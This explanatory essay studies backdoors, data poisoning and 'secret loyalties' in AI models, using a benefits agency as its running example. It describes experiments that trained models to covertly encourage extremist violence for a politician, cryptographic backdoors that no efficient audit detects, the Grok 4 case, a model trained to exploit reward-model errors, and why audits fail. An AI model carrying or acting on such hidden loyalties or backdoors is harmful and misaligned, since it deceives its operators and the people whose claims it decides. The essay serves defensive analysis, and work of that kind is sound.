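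In the same week, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, described how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Small suppliers often start from datasets and checkpoints published by others, so an honest supplier could unknowingly sell the agency a backdoor.

### Loyalty to a principal

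In the attacks described so far, the attacker chose in advance the trigger and roughly what the model would do in response. An attacker with many goals might prefer a model that could work out for itself how to help him. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition of an AI model to advance a particular actor's interests. Kwon and colleagues call that actor the principal in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.

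If the agency's payment agent were secretly loyal to a large landlord, it might read an ambiguous tenancy agreement generously when that landlord would receive the rent and ask for more documents when a rival would, even if nobody had foreseen either case.

| | Example in the benefits system | Hidden from the agency? | Serves a particular actor? | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed backdoor | Pays any claim that contains a certain mark | Yes | Whoever knows the mark | Yes |
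| Secret loyalty | Looks for ways to favour one landlord | Yes | Yes | Usually; writers differ on whether it must be |
| Open bias | Scores all private tenants as riskier | No, ordinary tests reveal it | Not necessarily | Sometimes |
| Published policy | Pays council tenants first, under a public rule | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Accidental misalignment | Gives complicated claims low scores because that kept the queue short in training | Often | No | No |

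The first two rows differ by degree. Forethought, a research organisation, describes two scales in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, its summary of the position paper. The first is when the model acts, from only on a narrow trigger to whenever it finds an opportunity, which it looks for in every conversation. The second is what the model does, from one fixed action to whatever it judges useful. A fixed backdoor is at the narrow end of both scales. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* draws a firmer line. A model that merely obeys anyone who types a password does not count as secretly loyal there, because it has no lasting preference for a particular person.

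Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first experimental models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. When a user voiced extreme views, the model was meant to encourage the user to act on them, even violently, if doing so would help a certain politician. It was meant to behave normally in all other conversations. In new conversations written by a different AI model, all three versions gave this encouragement about 70% of the time, but at most 1% of the time when the views favoured a different politician.

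A simple backdoor took far fewer examples to plant. With a fixed phrase as the trigger and a fixed sentence as the response, the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model worked 100% of the time after 896 examples. The loyalty needed about 67 times as many and still worked only 70% of the time. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. But the trigger was also more complex, since the model had to judge a user's views instead of matching a phrase, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

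The loyalty was also hard to limit to the intended politician. When Lamerton and Roger left out the training examples that showed when not to act, the model also encouraged extremism on behalf of other politicians, mainly ones politically close to the intended one, in 19 of 100 conversations. When an automated auditor given full details of the loyalty held freer conversations with the three main models, the behaviour appeared in only 40% to 50% of those conversations. Such uneven behaviour would make a general-purpose chatbot unreliable for serving a secret loyalty. A benefits system is an easier target, because it receives thousands of similar forms and a dishonest supplier knows exactly what they look like.

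The largest model in these experiments was an open one with 32 billion parameters, well behind frontier models. The results still show that a secret loyalty can be narrow enough to escape notice, since black-box audits found it only when the auditor knew which politician to ask about.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

Kwon and colleagues argue that researchers should treat secret loyalties as a distinct and neglected threat. Regulators, customers and the press can object to a loyalty that a developer writes into its published rules, but a secret loyalty is designed to avoid such scrutiny, so finding it takes technical work. Kwon and colleagues point out that people can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models. They also cite a frontier model in public use that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

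That model was xAI's Grok 4, and the person was Elon Musk. Users noticed the behaviour in July 2025. xAI acknowledged it and said that it was unintended and arose because the model could identify xAI as its maker.

This explanation is plausible. When a user asks for its opinion on a divisive subject, a model that can identify itself as an xAI product may look up the company owner's opinion even if nobody trained it to. Grok also looked up Musk's views in searches that users could see, which someone designing a secret loyalty would probably have avoided. But xAI would have good reason to call a deliberate bias an accident, and five months earlier one of its employees had changed Grok's instructions so that it ignored sources critical of Musk.

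It is impossible to tell from the behaviour alone whether someone planted it, but xAI's training records might contain the answer. Outsiders could also run an easier test by giving other companies' models the same search tool and questions. If those models looked up their developers' chief executives, an accident would become the more convincing explanation. Based on the public evidence, the behaviour probably emerged unintentionally.

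If so, whether Grok 4 had a secret loyalty depends on the definition. The definition in the position paper's abstract requires only that a model advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing it, and Grok 4 arguably did that until users noticed. Forethought's summary adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, and Banerjee also excludes accidents, so Grok 4 does not qualify under either of those definitions. It would have contained a backdoor if xAI had discovered the behavior before users did and deliberately kept quiet about it.

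Whether someone intended a model's secret loyalty matters when a public body assigns blame, but much less when it decides whether to use the model. If a benefits agency's AI agent consulted the owner of the company that made it before ruling on a claim, the agency would have to stop using the agent, even if no one had intended this behaviour.

The case is therefore weak evidence that people are planting loyalties in frontier models. If xAI's account is true, it is better evidence that a leading model can favour a particular person without its developer noticing before release.

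### How likely is an attack?

An outsider who poisons public text cannot know whether a developer will collect it, filter it out or train on it. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation and doubt it could instil a sophisticated loyalty. Anthropic makes a related point about the 250 documents. The main obstacle for attackers has always been getting a page into the training data rather than writing enough documents, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

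Planting poisoned data may not be very hard, though. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. That is more than 1,600 times the share of their largest model's data that 250 documents made up. Insiders have an even better chance. Banerjee and Aarne note that an employee who works on post-training can study the filters and write data that gets past them, and they suspect that companies vet this data less carefully. Developers also buy fine-tuning data from contractors. A public body should probably worry more about its supplier's staff and subcontractors than about strangers on the web.

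Attackers may also wait. Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, an older model, would have gained an attacker nothing valuable, because the model was not capable enough to make use of it. He expects a patient attacker to wait until an AI system can pass its loyalty on to its successors, since every earlier attempt risks discovery for little gain. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) likewise considers such attacks potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. Developers are working towards that point, so this reassurance may not last long.

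This work sets the bar high because it focuses on coups and seizures of power. A landlord who wants his tenants' claims approved has no need to wait for a highly capable model or to instill a broad loyalty. A fixed backdoor would serve him better because it takes fewer examples to plant and works more reliably. The difficulty of instilling broad loyalties is therefore only modest comfort to a benefits agency. It matters more to an army or an intelligence service, where an attacker could not foresee every situation in which he would want the model's help.

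A backdoor also has to last until the attacker uses it. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade with further training on clean data, but the one in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training. If a supplier retrains its model every few months, an outsider's backdoor may disappear before he can use it. An insider can plant it again but risks getting caught each time.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. This advantage holds only if the defender has kept the data and knows what to look for, and Clarke and colleagues' results show how harmless a poisoned batch can seem by itself. Comparing models from different suppliers may help more. Someone who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted its competitor's, so disagreement between the two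 on the same claims would be worth investigating. But if both companies had started from the same poisoned checkpoint, their models might well agree.

Kwon and colleagues put most weight on the principal. Accidental misalignment could take any form, but a secret loyalty has to favour somebody, so defenders can list the possible principals and test for each. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 automated conversations for each combination they tested. At that rate, testing 25 heads of state and technology executives in ten possible triggering situations each would take 25 × 10 × 20 = 5,000 conversations, which is quite feasible. The benefits agency has a much longer list, because any landlord, contractor or employee might be the principal. Testing for 5,000 of them would take a million claims, even if the agency had guessed the ten situations correctly.

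## Whether a hidden backdoor can be found

An auditor who doesn't know whom a backdoor serves could feed the system ordinary claims and look for odd decisions. If the trigger occurs by chance in one claim in a billion, the probability that a million random tests include it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.1%. The benefits agency receives a million claims in 500 days. To have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger, the auditor would need about three billion claims, which the agency would take about 4,100 years to receive.

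The one-in-a-billion figure is also too favourable to the auditor. An attacker who picks ten lower-case letters at random has 26¹⁰ strings to choose from, about 141 trillion, and an honest claimant is unlikely to type the one he picks. Even if the auditor came across the trigger, she would have to notice that one approval among a million was wrong.

She could do better by deliberately searching for the trigger or by looking inside the model. Cryptographers have proved that both methods can fail completely, at least for some models.

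### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

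The definition of "undetectable" compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a model h. The dishonest one returns a model h̃ and a key. Another program uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The definition therefore covers efficient tests that nobody has invented yet, but not an auditor with unlimited computing time.

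How hard this is to achieve depends on what the auditor may see. Against a black-box audit, where she can only send inputs and read answers, Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature, the same tool with which an official signs a weights file:

1. The company creates a pair of signing keys and keeps the private one.
2. It adds a component to the model that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a signature on that message.
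3. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

Without the private key, the auditor cannot find any input on which the altered model and the original differ. The method works on any model. Its only assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Digital signatures in general depend on the same assumption.

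An auditor who opened the file might well spot the added component, since this construction does not hide it. She could not trigger the backdoor, but a signature checker inside a loan model would be enough to raise suspicion.

The white-box result is more surprising, because the auditor receives the architecture, the weights and the training data and still cannot detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The company follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data, but draws those weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. To distinguish them from ordinary random numbers, the auditor would have to solve problems about lattices, or regular grids of points, that cryptographers consider hard enough to build encryption on. A similar proof for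 another one-layer network assumes that nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. One weakness of the lattice version is that the company activates the backdoor by adding the key to the input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction.

These results do not show that backdoors used in practice are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept. Developers normally go on to train all of a network's weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box backdoor would survive that training. Language models are also far more complicated than the networks in the proof. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) narrowed this gap by extending white-box undetectability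 to a large class of deep networks.

The attacker also needs a good deal of control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot get this kind of protection merely by attaching false labels to training examples. If 10,000 labelled examples teach the attacker's model to recognise a trigger, an auditor with 10,000 such examples of her own can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a trigger rule that is too hard for her model to learn, because the attacker's own model could not have learned it either.

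Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither side's models did better than chance.

However, the auditor needs representative examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor, and getting them was her original problem. In one of Kaneko's experiments, an existing search tool supplied good enough examples when the trigger consisted of up to eight strings that all had to appear together, but it mostly failed with ten. The tool also had to be given the model's triggered output, which an auditor often won't know. Even so, the result means that a provably undetectable backdoor would have to come from somebody who controls the weights or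 the random numbers used in training, such as the supplier, rather than from a stranger who slips mislabelled examples into the data.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

If an auditor cannot find the backdoor in advance, the agency might still catch the trigger in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f and the distribution from which inputs come.
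2. Chance picks one input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which. She can examine the function in full.

The trigger in the game has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, he could make the honest and the altered function interchangeable, and no defence would work. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the defender's task is harder in practice than in the game.

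Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can detect inputs that trigger a backdoor if the functions in question are efficiently learnable and the attacker has corrupted a small enough share of inputs. The defender draws small samples of the suspect function's answers, trains a model on each sample, and compares the models' majority answer on a given input with the suspect function's answer. Because most samples will miss the few corrupted inputs, she rejects the input if the two answers differ.

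Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for functions in general. The proof uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour the result came from. A language model whose supplier has edited its weights directly is probably closer to the general case than to the learnable one.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a claim and gives its answer at the end of a branch. If every combination of answers is equally likely, a branch that only one claim in a billion reaches must ask about 30 questions, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. In a tree with 1,000 branches, at most about one claim in a million (1,000/2³⁰) ends up on a branch that long. The defender can therefore flag every claim that does and will rarely flag an honest one. Real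 claims are not spread so evenly, so a benefits agency using this rule would also flag some people whose circumstances are just unusual. A caseworker could review those claims, so this is one of the few theoretical defences an agency could use more or less as it stands.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) ask whether a tax authority could remove any backdoor from a fraud-detection model bought from a company it doesn't trust, without first checking whether there is one. People similarly wash their hands without checking for germs, and washing does no harm if there are none.

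They illustrate the principle with a program that adds numbers, with results that wrap round like a clock. Suppose it gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. The user wants 312 + 455, which may be one of them. She picks a random number, say 207, and uses the program to compute 312 + 207 and 455 − 207. She then uses it to add the two results, 519 and 248, and gets 767. The probability that all three answers are correct is at least 0.85³, or 61%. If she repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of error falls quickly, and she doesn't need to know which inputs are bad.

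Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some prediction models. These methods need only black-box access and do not rely on the supplier's honesty. They do require the true answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, such as one close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, or to a shallow decision tree. The cleaned model is then accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

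This is of limited help to the benefits agency. Housing benefit is roughly linear in income and rent, but the agency calculates it with a few rules and does not need a model. It bought the scoring model because nobody knows a simple formula for identifying claims that contain errors. These proofs apply even less to the letters that its payment agent reads.

### What auditors have found

Experimental results are more mixed than the theorems. In most experiments, researchers plant a hidden behaviour and test whether an auditor can find it.

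Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which the company trained a model to pursue whatever it believed the automated scorers used in training would rate highly, including by exploiting their mistakes. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three found it by combining behavioural tests, searches of the training data and tools that identify concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. The result is encouraging for audits with access to a model's internals and training data, but such an objective affects many ordinary answers, so it gives auditors more to notice than a backdoor triggered by a single phrase.

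Lamerton and Roger gave auditors only black-box access to models trained to have a narrow secret loyalty to one politician. They varied how much the auditors knew and tried five techniques, such as questioning the model directly or writing the beginning of its answer for it. At the three levels where the auditors did not know the politician, none of the 3,150 answers collected from seven trained models revealed the loyalty. Once the auditors knew the politician, the best technique worked 17% of the time on one model, but most combinations of technique and model still revealed nothing. An automated auditor with full details did better, but some of its apparent detections are worth little, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations even before it was trained to be loyal.

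In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looking for hidden behaviours did best with black-box tools, especially ones that had other models write varied prompts. The agent used various tools to audit 56 models built to have hidden behaviours that they do not admit to when asked. Many of these behaviours, such as excessive deference or opposition to AI regulation, can surface in a wide range of conversations, which may explain why the result differs from Lamerton and Roger's.

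Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data than the finished model. They asked another AI model to rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. Poisoned conversations received the highest ratings even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although false alarms became more common. These conversations stood out because they encouraged political violence. A poisoned record in the benefits agency's past claims would look like any other claim that a caseworker had found to be correct.

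#### With the weights in hand

An agency that buys an open model gets the weights but seldom the training data. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well an auditor can find a backdoor using the weights. They made about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor knew which behaviour to worry about, such as a model that calls harmful requests safe, but did not know the trigger and had no clean copy of the model for comparison.

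The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random words and word fragments, added each in turn to about 150 test prompts, and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, they had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the experiment shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger among candidates but doesn't test whether she would have thought of it. The list also has to stay short. Testing single words took about 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million trials per model, and testing all pairs of those words would take about 86 billion.

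Three methods that used the model's weights to guide the search never recovered the planted trigger, but kept finding other strings that made the model misbehave. In one safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the answer, so ranking the trigger first was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues reasonably point out that a buyer should reject a model this easy to manipulate anyway.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) assumes that the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour, but has a public model she trusts. She trains this clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts do not contain the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal workings but not its hidden ones. She then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts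 and looks for the topics where their internal activity differs most.

The method gave a signal on all eight backdoored models in the test. One of these reacted when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The auditor's prompts did not include this trigger, but ordinary questions about Harry Potter already scored six standard deviations above the norm, which could have led her to it. A trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters has no related topics, so the method would probably miss it unless the string happened to be among her prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues also admit that they deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups of prompts close to the triggers, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

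Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on models memorising some of their training data. It gets the model to reproduce memorised text, collects the fragments that keep recurring, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal activity. The auditor needs the weights but does not need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code. The scanner has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary with the context. It also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation.

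The same threat analysis describes a less demanding check that can run while a model is in use. Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of models with known backdoors. Given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one in which it was not, a probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time, even without information about the trigger. An agency could run such a probe each time the model processes a claim, but it may not work on a backdoor planted by someone who knew about the probe.

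#### Seven years of planted triggers

The longest effort is the TrojAI programme, announced in 2019 by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Researchers produced large collections of models, some clean and some with planted triggers, and outside teams had to tell them apart. The collections covered image recognition, language, game-playing and cyber security. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

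Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has similar clean models to compare them with, but is much weaker on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input that would cause it. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, particularly as the models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. Even after finding a trigger, the teams had no reliable way to remove the backdoor without damaging the model or to confirm that nothing remained.

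They also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows, and anyone who notices can exploit this. An auditor who finds a trigger therefore can't conclude from it alone that someone planted a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. That seems slightly too pessimistic given the results of Haselhorst and colleagues, though those results concern models much smaller than the leading ones. The programme's findings are fairly good news for the agency's scoring model, which is small and has a fixed list of inputs.

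| Experiment | What the auditor could see | What she knew beforehand | What she found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's game | Three teams: weights and training data. One team: answers only | That something might be wrong | The objective, by three teams of four; the team with answers only failed |
| Lamerton and Roger, finished models | Answers only | Up to the kind of conversation, but not the politician | Nothing in 3,150 answers |
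| The same | Answers only | The politician | The loyalty, in at most 17% of answers |
| Hughes and colleagues | Weights | The feared behaviour, and a list that contained the trigger | The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights, and a clean public model | Nothing about the trigger or behaviour | A signal on eight of eight backdoored models |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Nothing about the trigger or behaviour | A working trigger in most of six models |
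| TrojAI | Weights, often with similar clean models | That some models had planted triggers | Many triggers in smaller models; poor prospects for large language models |

These results suggest that an auditor gains more from knowing what to look for, or from seeing the training data, than from asking more questions. They cannot be used to rank the methods, because the backdoors and the definitions of success differed.

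### Whether publishing the weights or the code settles the matter

Suppliers and officials sometimes offer openness as proof that a system has no backdoor. This argument is reasonable for rules written in code. Any competent programmer could have found Eddie Tipton's extra conditions by reading the code of his number generator, and the Polish ministry could have answered some of its critics by publishing the source code of its case-allocation program. Readers would still have needed evidence that the ministry was running the version it had published.

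For a trained model the argument is much weaker. The source code describes how to train and run the model, but a poisoned model can have exactly the same code as a clean one. Any backdoor is in the weights, in a form that nobody can read. All the models in ToxScreen had open weights, yet half the triggers did not rank first on a list that included them. The white-box theorem goes further, because it applies even when the auditor has the weights and the training data and the supplier followed the published procedure. The auditor would also have to verify where the random numbers came from.

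Publishing a model's weights still helps people look for backdoors. An auditor cannot use Haselhorst's method or Microsoft's scanner on a model that she can only query, and hundreds of outsiders may try things that one hired auditor would not. A buyer can also keep a fixed copy and check that it has not changed. But people can download the weights without learning how the developer trained the model, and modified copies circulate freely. The TrojAI report concludes that the rise of open-weight models makes it more important to understand where a model came from, according to *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026).

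### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that one in 100 models on the market has a backdoor, and that an audit finds half of the backdoors without raising false alarms. Of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor. The audit catches 50 of these and passes the other 50, together with the 9,900 clean models. A model that has passed then has a 50 in 9,950 chance of containing a backdoor, or about 0.5%, compared with 1% before the audit. If the audit caught 95% of the backdoors, the chance would fall to about 0.05%. The chance would stay at 1% if the audit could never find a backdoor, as with the black-box questioning of Lamerton and Roger's models by auditors who did not know the politician.

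The value of an audit therefore depends on its detection rate, which the audit itself does not reveal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post by Anthropic researchers, raises the same problem of how to know whether an audit caught everything. The benefits agency could estimate the rate by having a separate team plant backdoors in several copies of the scoring model, mix these with untouched copies, and count how many the auditor finds. If she finds all of 20 altered copies, her detection rate for backdoors of that kind is probably above 86%, because with a lower rate she would have had less than a 5% chance of finding all 20.

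The count is weak evidence about other kinds of backdoor, and a dishonest supplier would avoid the kinds that auditors are known to catch. If an auditor who has passed such a test finds nothing in the file, the buyer can conclude that it probably contains none of the backdoors the auditor has shown she can find. That covers much of the risk if the supplier is careless or an outsider poisoned the data. A clean audit should reassure the agency much less if it distrusts the supplier itself, because only the supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test would find.

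## Whether anyone should be allowed a backdoor

Audits are weakest against a dishonest supplier, so the benefits agency also needs a rule that forbids planting backdoors, including those an auditor could not have found. Police and intelligence services have argued for decades that such rules should make exceptions for them, at least in communications. Legislators who worry about dangerous AI now want a guaranteed way to turn it off.

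### The argument for a ban without exceptions

Opponents of all backdoors claim that nobody can reserve one for its intended holder, because sooner or later someone else will find it, steal the key or force the holder to open it. Secrecy also removes accountability, because no outsider can check who used the backdoor and why. In public decisions, a claimant appealing a refusal can't challenge an intervention that neither she nor the appeal tribunal knows about, as happened to the branch managers who used Horizon.

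Even if all of this is true, an exception might still be worth the harm it does. House searches do harm too, and most people accept them if a judge has signed a warrant. The argument rules out every exception only if an open, documented control could do any good that a hidden one does.

Lawful investigation is one of three purposes for which supporters want exceptions. In a statement quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), the British government said that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different. Refusing such access also creates a security risk. *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018) points out that police who cannot get access through the provider have to hack the suspect's device instead. To do this, governments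 need a stock of security flaws that they have not reported to the manufacturer, and criminals can exploit the same flaws.

Another purpose of a backdoor is recovery, for example if the only administrator with the master password dies, or if the supplier goes bankrupt with thousands of claims unpaid. The last purpose is to stop a system that has become dangerous or been stolen. Secrecy helps here, because a thief who knows about a stop mechanism will try to remove it.

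### Dual EC, Athens and Salt Typhoon

It is mathematically possible to reserve a backdoor for chosen users. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor, for example, can be used only by someone with the private key. Three well-documented cases bear on the separate question of whether organisations can keep such a key to themselves.

Dual EC is a random number generator that NIST published in 2006. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the traffic. The generator holds a secret number s and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. In each round it computes sQ and outputs most of that point's x-coordinate. It then computes sP, whose x-coordinate becomes the next s. Suppose somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ. She takes one output, tries the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and so recovers sQ. Then she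 multiplies by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives her the next s, and with it every later output. Without d, nobody can feasibly do the same.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the US National Security Agency had engineered the weakness. NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

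Juniper Networks had used Dual EC in its firewalls since 2008, with its own Q. In 2012 somebody got into Juniper's code and replaced that Q with another. Juniper discovered the change only in December 2015. A team led by the computer scientist Stephen Checkoway analyzed the software and found that a second generator, which was meant to disguise Dual EC's output, had never run because of a bug. Whoever chose the new Q could therefore have decrypted traffic through the firewalls for about three years.

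The case shows that if a design has a place for a key, an intruder may not need the original, because he can install his own by changing a single constant. It does not show that the NSA lost its key. A supplier's signature backdoor in a loan or benefits model would have the same weakness.

In Athens, intruders exploited a wiretapping function that Ericsson had built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. Vodafone had not bought the program that staff would have used to order and record taps. The intruders installed software that operated the function directly, and they listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister, from around the time of the 2004 Olympics until early 2005. Ericsson found the software while investigating why text messages were not arriving. The case is good evidence that a dormant access function is dangerous when the controls around it are missing.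 It is weaker evidence that a function with proper controls is dangerous, although the intruders might have been able to bypass an installed log too.

A 1994 law requires US carriers to be able to tap lines on a court order. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several carriers and apparently reached the systems used for these taps. A month later, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied some information about court-ordered requests, as well as many call records and the private communications of a small number of people in politics and government.

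The public record does not show that the hackers came in through the wiretap systems, so they might have got the call records even if those systems had not existed. But a foreign service can use a list of tapped lines to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching, and that list exists only because the carriers keep one for the police. *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann and fourteen co-authors, 2015) describes an earlier case in which Chinese hackers obtained Google's database of surveillance targets.

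All three cases concern eavesdropping. An intruder who takes over a wiretap hears the conversation without changing it, but one who takes over a backdoor into a payment system can move money or stop somebody's rent payments. A backdoor in a decision system can therefore do more harm, and there is less need for it. Police ask for exceptional access to messages because the provider often can't read them. The benefits agency can read its own records, so a detective with a warrant can ask for them. If the suspect works at the agency, the detective has to keep the investigation secret from her, but a read-only copy of the logs, approved by the agency's head or an outside inspector, should be enough, because investigating decisions doesn't require the ability to alter them.

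### *Keys Under Doormats* and the GCHQ principles

Neumann and his co-authors, who include Bruce Schneier and Susan Landau, accept lawful surveillance in principle. They object to building access into every product, for three technical reasons:

- Secure services delete each decryption key right after use, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last month's messages. Exceptional access would reverse this practice.
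- Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add and test the feature. Each new feature can interact with others to create flaws, and testing is harder when the feature has to work in secret.
- Whoever holds the keys becomes a target. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but police want data too quickly for that.

"Keys Under Doormats" identifies jurisdiction as perhaps the greatest obstacle to backdoors. If Britain can compel a company to provide access, China can demand the same, and somebody has to decide which governments qualify. The paper also questions whether backdoors are needed. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, but this did not happen.

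Levy and Robinson, who were technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, concede much of this. They write that a key that opens every user's data would be "catastrophically dumb" and that police cannot expect access every time. They set out six principles, including that a person at the provider should carry out each authorised request, that access should not fundamentally change the trust between provider and user, and that the details should be open to expert scrutiny. They suggest that the provider could silently add a police officer to a suspect's encrypted group chat. The encryption would remain intact, and the app would suppress the notice that someone had joined.

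Landau (2018), in *Exceptional Access*, praises the principles but argues that the proposal fails to meet them. The provider would have to change how the participants' devices agree on keys, which adds complexity, and deceive users about who is listening, which end-to-end encryption exists to prevent. She recalls that after a false press report of a backdoor in WhatsApp, some journalists and human rights workers considered moving to less secure services. Experts could reassure them only because WhatsApp had published its design.

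Landau is right about the trust principle, because a promise that nobody else is listening means little if the provider may secretly break it. Levy and Robinson also have a point, since users already depend on the provider to connect them to the right people and send them honest updates. Their proposal relies on this dependence, but it would also give the provider an ongoing duty to do what is now only a possible abuse.

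### The order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a company a technical capability notice, which orders it to maintain the ability to help investigators. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot hand that data over. In February 2025, after receiving a notice, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. The notice covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

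The US government objected, and in August 2025 its intelligence director announced that Britain had dropped the demand. The Financial Times then reported a new order, issued in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes this order as limited to British users. Apple challenged it in July 2026.

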